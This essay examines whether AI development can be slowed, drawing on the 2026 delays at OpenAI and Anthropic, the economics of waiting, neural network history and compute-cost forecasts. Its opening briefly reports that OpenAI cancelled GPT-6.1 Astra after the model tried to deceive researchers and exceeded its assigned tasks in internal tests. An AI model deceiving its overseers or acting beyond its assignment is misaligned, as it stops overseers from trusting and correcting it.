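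At the end of September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

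Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November. Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. The company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Smaller experiments continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

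### Delay and giving up

All of these were delays. Each company expected to continue, and most of the work had resumed within weeks. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 but not that kind of system. In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The passage appears in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

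The delays were also short given how fast the models were improving. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. At double speed, a company that loses six weeks in a year still does work that would previously have taken about 21 months. Investors did not seem to mind the delays. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, although a broker also began recommending them that day.

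A delay can still be worthwhile. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Waiting delays benefits they want sooner, but developing the technology is risky because they can't undo it. Restraint today keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of doing 500 worth of damage. Building it at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20 on average, so a ban would be better. Now suppose that waiting a year loses 10 but reveals whether the technology is safe. Waiting, and then building only if it is safe, is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 on average, which is better than either building now or never building. But this works only if people learn something during the year and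 can still stop afterwards.

The history of genetic engineering is encouraging on the first condition. In 1974, biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year to agree on safety rules, and then resumed the experiments. This delayed the technology by months and made it more acceptable, and a large industry followed.

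It is less clear that people learn much by waiting to build AI. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had since done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack weakens the claim about harm but arguably supports the claim about learning, since nobody would have learned how the agents behaved without building them.

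The pauses also depended on the companies remaining willing. Amodei therefore wants a law, which UA.News quotes him calling the only way to ensure that everyone complies. His proposals include blocking the training or release of models that reach certain levels of ability until their safety measures have improved to match. He would also make companies wait, initially for about 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the same article.

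By early December 2026, AI companies were asking for a limit that the US government was unwilling to impose. Trump had responded sceptically to the September calls for a slower pace, and the Associated Press reported that month that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. An agreement among the companies to slow down might not be legal without the government's help, since competitors who agree to make less of something can look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

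### Few companies and great cost

Borretti argues that AI should be easier to restrain than most technologies because so few people can advance it. By his count only two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to get slightly further. A small group of researchers moves back and forth between them and DeepMind. "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" he asks. He says it would have been easier to argue in the early decades of the Cold War that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread, since countries as different as Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland wanted them, whereas only the United States and China are now in the race for advanced AI. Lovely also thinks AI is easier to control because it is concentrated in a few expensive projects.

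This is the best argument for restraint. The earlier arithmetic supports it, since three possible builders are much more likely to all abstain than thirty are. Companies also can't easily hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city, whereas He Jiankui could hide his work in an ordinary clinic. But as AI Impacts points out, it may be hard to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

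Having few rivals doesn't make AI companies less afraid of one another. Amodei's figures give a rough idea of how long each kind of restraint could delay AGI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one American company stopped for good, that would delay AGI by perhaps a few months. If a law stopped all of the American companies, the delay might be a year or so, or longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American methods. Only an agreement that included China could delay it by decades.

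Borretti thinks such an agreement is possible because if Americans can understand that superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can the Chinese, and neither government wants to destroy its own country. This argument requires both governments to believe that the danger is real and comes from the technology itself, and that neither of them could control the result. Not everyone who worries about the danger accepts that premise. Amodei cites the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first as a reason not to stop.

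The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed over a similar question of trust. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority but let the United States keep its own bombs until inspections were in place. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons AI writers have drawn from that period, cites the warning that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A deal that froze AI while American companies were a year ahead would have this flaw too. The review also notes that governments seriously considered radical plans for a short time after the war, and suggests that AI could create another brief opening.

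Maas is also cautious because he found that countries and companies had more often shown restraint when a technology needed many years of work without a profitable product, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies sell each new model within months, and several compete. Public hostility may be growing, but a great many people use the products.

The high cost of AI may not last either. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods were halving the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $55 million in five years and about $300,000 in ten, even if chips got no cheaper. A handful of governments could watch everyone able to spend $10 billion, but too many people and organizations can spend $300,000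 for governments to watch them all.

The estimate is uncertain, and the trend is unlikely to hold unchanged for ten years. The estimate also concerns performance that somebody has already reached, and the first AGI might be much more expensive than later systems. A ban would probably slow the trend, because many of the savings come from researchers at the companies it would stop, but some of that research would continue in universities and on products that remained legal. A law limiting the size of training runs would have to lower the limit as methods improved, and would apply to more companies and laboratories each time.

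## What set the dates in AI's own history

Researchers have been building artificial neural networks since the 1950s, and for most of that time the networks did very little. Their history is a good test of the four views because the curiosity, the ideas, the chips and the money arrived at different times.

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. It learns when a program changes the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The table lists seven steps from the first well-known learning machine of this kind to GPT-4. The last column is a judgement, because usually more than one thing was missing.

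| Year | Step | What had mainly been missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine for sorting simple patterns | An idea, namely a rule for adjusting the weights |
| 1986 | Backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers | Belief, since the method already existed |
| 2007 | Graphics chips that programmers could easily use for other work | Software, and before that a mass market to pay for the chips |
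| 2012 | The Toronto network that recognised objects in photographs | Data and computing power |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | An idea |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Belief that a far bigger network was worth paying for |
| 2022 | The training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 | Money |

The perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and gave one of two answers depending on whether the total passed a threshold. After each mistake, a simple rule adjusted the weights. As Brooks notes, scientists had published models of neurons as early as 1943, so the new part was the learning. But the perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights, and no setting of them can make it recognise "either A or B but not both". A network with more layers can do this, but Rosenblatt had no good way to train one.

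Backpropagation supplied the way. It starts from the error *E* in the network's answer and works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight *w* would change that error. It then replaces each weight with

*w* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the first invention of the method to 1963 and the second to 1976. The third, by a group that included Hinton, became famous through a paper of 1986. An idea that people found three times in a quarter of a century was hardly out of reach, but few of them had any use for it.

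Even after 1986 the method took another 26 years to produce a result that convinced most of the field. Hooker blames the hardware. Training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications can happen at once. Ordinary processors worked through their instructions one after another and fetched data from memory through a single channel. Graphics chips do many simple sums at the same time, because displaying a video game means calculating the colours of a great many pixels. They were awkward to use for anything else until Nvidia released CUDA, a set of programming tools that Epoch AI dates to 2007. Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the job with two cores and four graphics chips.

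The Toronto network of 2012 also needed photographs, and it learned from about 1.2 million that people hired over the internet had sorted into a thousand categories for a project called ImageNet. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the next best entry in the contest. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) attributes the result to the use of more data and more computing power than anyone had used before. Clark was a technology journalist in 2012 and later co-founded Anthropic.

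In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer. Earlier language networks processed a sentence one word at a time, which left most of a graphics chip's capacity unused. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once during training. The idea was new, but much of its value came from how well it suited chips that were already on sale.

The next advance depended on somebody being willing to pay for it. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. Early in 2020 OpenAI's researchers had reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the computing power *C* used to train it grows, roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05. A hundred times the computing power therefore cuts the error by about a fifth. The improvement is small, but a company could now estimate it before spending the money. Clark,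 who had joined OpenAI soon after its founding, recalls feeling that he and Amodei were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there".

This history gives some support to the view that accidents and other people's choices shape technology. Nobody designed graphics chips for AI, and Hooker calls their usefulness for it a fluke. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines. Capsule networks, a newer design meant to correct weaknesses in how ordinary networks recognise objects, run reasonably well on standard processors but very badly on the specialised chips that AI companies now buy. They might have failed anyway, and Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Weather forecasters and physicists also wanted chips that could do many calculations at once, so something similar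 would probably have appeared without video games, but perhaps much later and at a higher price.

### The years when funding dried up

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving what single-layer perceptrons could not do, and most researchers took this as a reason to give up on neural networks. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing report on AI for a British research council, which then cut its support for the field at most universities. The American defence research agency, DARPA, also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. Funding for AI rose again in the early 1980s and fell towards the end of the decade. Researchers call the periods of reduced funding AI winters.

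The cuts hit all of AI, but neural networks were unfashionable even when money was plentiful. Most of the money went to symbolic AI, in which researchers tried to write down knowledge as explicit rules. Hinton's doctoral supervisor urged him to switch to symbolic AI for the sake of his career. Hooker points out that AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Brooks says the field "was declared dead many times" but that a few brave or stubborn people carried on.

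By 1986 these people had the desire and most of the ideas, but their work over the next twenty years was useful for a few jobs, such as reading handwritten cheques, and otherwise disappointing.

Money might have helped, but only in enormous amounts. The Toronto team trained its network in about six days on two gaming cards, which cost around $500 each and could together do about 3 trillion calculations a second. In 1984 a Cray X-MP with four processors, one of the fastest computers in the world, cost about $15 million and could do at most about 800 million calculations a second. One Cray would have taken about 65 years to do the same work. A hundred would have taken about eight months and cost $1.5 billion, more than the American government's whole Strategic Computing Initiative spent in the 1980s. This estimate leaves out the Crays' memory, which was far too small, and the difficulty of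 making a hundred of them work together.

Cost aside, a rich government could arguably have assembled the computing power for the 2012 result nearly thirty years earlier. Someone would also have had to scan and label a million photographs. Nobody considered doing this, because nobody had good evidence that it would work, and the cheapest way to get that evidence was to run the experiment.

Some people tried to sell better hardware for AI. The Connection Machine of 1985 had thousands of small processors working at once, but Hooker notes that its maker went bankrupt after DARPA's money ran out. Other groups designed chips for neural networks, but designing a new chip cost too much for so few customers, and each generation of ordinary processors soon caught up. Graphics chips didn't have this problem because millions of people bought them to play games.

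### Hinton's estimate of his own importance

At a 2025 conference, an interviewer asked Hinton whether he regretted his part in developing AI. Hinton answered that science is rarely the work of one person. He said things would have been delayed a lot without Newton or Einstein, but "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two," so he didn't feel very guilty. The exchange appears in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

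That is a reason for caution, since a small estimate is also a comforting one. He gave no calculation, and another remark in the same interview points to a longer delay. He said that twenty or forty years ago, perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on ideas like his. If the work took forty years, and the time needed was inversely proportional to the number of people doing it, then removing one average researcher out of a hundred would have added about five months, and removing one who was worth ten of the others about four years.

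Other researchers' work suggests that particular teams affected when advances arrived, but only slightly. Yann LeCun in Paris and David Parker in California independently described forms of backpropagation in about 1985, so the 1986 paper probably brought it forward by only a year or two. In Switzerland, Dan Cireșan and his colleagues were training deep networks on graphics chips in 2010 and winning image contests with them in 2011. Without the Toronto team, someone else might well have won the ImageNet contest with a neural network a year or two later.

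But delays to separate steps don't simply add up, because an idea that arrives decades before the hardware it needs can come years later without changing the final date. If backpropagation had become well known in 1991 instead of 1986, it would still have been ready long before programmable graphics chips, and the 2012 result might still have come in 2012. This is the best argument for Hinton's low figure, but it works only for his early contributions. By 2012 the chips and the photographs were both available, so any delay in using them would have delayed the result.

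"A week or two" is therefore probably too low, and a few months to a couple of years seems more reasonable. Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students on the Toronto team, later co-founded OpenAI, and nobody can say how much later GPT-3 would have come if he had studied something else. The estimate is also for Hinton leaving a field of a hundred people in 1986. Hundreds of thousands of people now work on AI, as Hinton says, so a single resignation today should matter much less.

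### Whether GPT-4 could have come in 2020

Barnett and colleagues base their two-year wait for GPT-4 on Nvidia's revenue, from which they infer that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020. They show no calculation, though a claim about availability requires one.

Nvidia's revenue shows how many chips the whole world was buying. If the world's customers together bought enough chips for GPT-4 in 2020, one of them could in principle have bought them all. Whether anyone would have done so depends on the price. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu helped to write, estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. It puts the cost of the training run at only $40 million, which covers electricity and the value the chips lost while in use.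 A company that has another use for the chips afterwards can treat GPT-4 as costing $40 million, but somebody still has to find the $800 million first.

The same hardware would have cost more in 2020. Epoch AI's older study of 470 graphics chips found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.46 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, the price two years earlier would have been 2^(2/2.46), or about 1.76, times as high, which comes to $1.4 billion. That is more than the $1 billion Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2019. Google or Microsoft could have paid it, but they had seen no evidence yet that a language model would be worth the money.

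GPT-3 provided the evidence in the middle of 2020. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used $4 million worth of computing hardware to develop GPT-3 and $90 million worth for GPT-4, counting experiments as well as the final run. The number of contributors rose from 25 to 284. It takes time to persuade investors, hire that many people and build a machine of that size, and two years is fast. Barnett and colleagues are right that GPT-4 came soon after it became possible. But it also had to follow a cheaper model that made people want it, so the two-year gap reflects demand as much as chips.

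### How many years a bigger budget buys

Because computing gets steadily cheaper, a buyer can reach a given scale either by waiting or by paying more. If the price of computing halves every *h* years, a buyer who is willing to spend *k* times as much gets there earlier by

*h* × log₂ *k* years.

For a buyer who spends 100 times more, log₂ *k* is 6.64. With a halving time of 2.5 years, a common assumption in 2020, that buyer can afford a given amount of computing power about 16.6 years earlier. Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. That rate makes the lead 11.3 years, with a range of about 9 to 15. The improvement has also been uneven. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

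By the same formula, at the older rate, raising spending from $4 million to $90 million made GPT-4's scale reachable 11 years sooner. A developer that never exceeded GPT-3's budget would have had to wait until about 2033.

This overstates the advantage, because methods improve as well as chips. If better methods keep halving the required computing power every eight months, the cost of matching GPT-4 falls much faster than the price of chips. The increase in OpenAI's budget would then have brought the model forward by a little over two years, and a hundredfold increase would bring one forward by about three. Later events fit the shorter figure quite well. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, which did better than the original GPT-4 on many tests, cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That sum excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments.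 DeepSeek also started from methods that richer companies had paid to develop, so if nobody had spent the larger sums, the cheap model would probably have come later too.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, provides estimates that can be used to separate the effect of higher spending from that of better chips. Since 2020, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year. Training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and since 2023 the performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Multiplying those two factors gives 5.2, close to the growth in computing power. Counted in doublings, about three quarters of the growth came from higher spending and one quarter from better chips. Training runs have grown roughly ten-thousandfold since 2020, but with flat budgets and the same improvement in chips, they would have grown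 only about elevenfold.

The cost of individual training runs is uncertain. Cottier and colleagues found that it had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and expected the most expensive run to pass $1 billion by 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, estimates that it rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, which would put it at about $400 million, well below the trend. Companies now publish few details of their largest runs, so the estimates may miss the most expensive ones.

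Spending by whole companies is easier to track. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At an annual rate, that is about 90 times as much, so the buyer who spends 100 times more almost exists. Some of this money pays for running models for customers rather than training them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

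Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which own most of the big data centres, invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, puts their total for the year at up to $740 billion. In the spring they had planned up to $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. The companies' market value fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their results, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more in the quarter than they took in.

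Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judges that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest laboratories are planning projects that cost far more than their profits. Investment must eventually reach a limit. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year, a little under 1 per cent of world output. It could perhaps grow tenfold, but a hundredfold increase would take most of the world economy. A single training run can still grow by taking a larger share of existing chips, most of which now do other work.

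If budgets level off and chips keep improving at the current rate, a hundredfold increase in training compute will take about eleven years, compared with less than three recently. Unless better methods make up the difference, AGI would then be more likely to arrive in the next few years than in the same number of years after that.

### Forecasts based on hardware

Several well-known forecasters have dated AI by estimating how much computing power the human brain has and when computers will match it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The largest supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, though at a higher price, and nothing resembling human intelligence followed. By 1998 Moravec had raised his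 estimate of the brain to 100 trillion operations a second and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. He now gave a separate, later date of around 2040 for robots that could reason like people. His hardware forecast was good, since a $1,600 gaming card released in 2022 could do about 80 trillion calculations a second.

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts went wrong in the opposite way. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by about 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. Graphics cards sold at that price around 2020 fell short by a factor of several hundred. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through written conversation. By 2025 language models were passing five-minute versions of the test. In 2024 he was still predicting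 human-level AI by 2029. If he turns out to be right, it will be hard to credit his hardware estimate.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most careful forecast of this kind. She estimated a wide range for the computing power needed to train a system as capable as a brain, which is much more than the power needed to run one. She then asked when somebody would be able and willing to buy that much, so she had to forecast budgets as well as chips. Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly left budgets out. She assumed that the performance a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, very close to what Epoch AI later measured for the years up to 2021. She also assumed that better methods would halve the computing power needed every two or three years, which now looks too slow. Her median date for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution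 did was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Their mixed record suggests that the price of computing is fairly predictable, but its consequences are much less so. Hinton told his interviewer that ten years earlier he would have said it would take thirty years to build a machine that could answer any question like a not very good expert. It took less than ten. He knew the field as well as anyone, and chip prices over that period were mostly as expected, but he didn't foresee how well large networks would work or how much people would then pay for them.

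### What present forecasts take for granted

Today's forecasts often address a narrower question than the one people ask. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When AI Impacts asked others a very similar question about occupations instead of tasks, the corresponding date was 2116. That gap of nearly seventy years is a reason not to take either date very seriously.

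Because of that wording, 2047 is an estimate of when machines could do the work if researchers carry on much as before. A law limiting training would not prove the respondents wrong, because they were not asked about one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in April 2025, has one ending in which the leading company races ahead and another in which it slows down. The endings diverge only in the autumn of 2027, when the company already has AI that does research better than its staff. The dates before that assume that nobody stops earlier. Clark's optimism about the technology is also conditional. He writes that it will keep advancing "as long as we give it the resources it needs". The pauses of 2026 were far too short to invalidate either forecast, but they show that the condition can fail.

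AI can be available before it is widely used. In July 2026 about 22 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however fast the models improve. They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

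Test scores don't determine how soon AI will be good enough for ordinary work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small research organisation, and its tasks may be unusually hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for the wide use of AI than for the first working AGI. A company could build AGI while most firms were still deciding whether to buy a chatbot, especially if its own models were doing much of the research. But slow adoption could also delay AGI, because revenue would grow slowly and AI companies would have to persuade investors to pay for each larger generation of models. In the autumn of 2026 investors were still paying, but the fall in technology shares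 suggests that some had begun to doubt that the spending was worthwhile.
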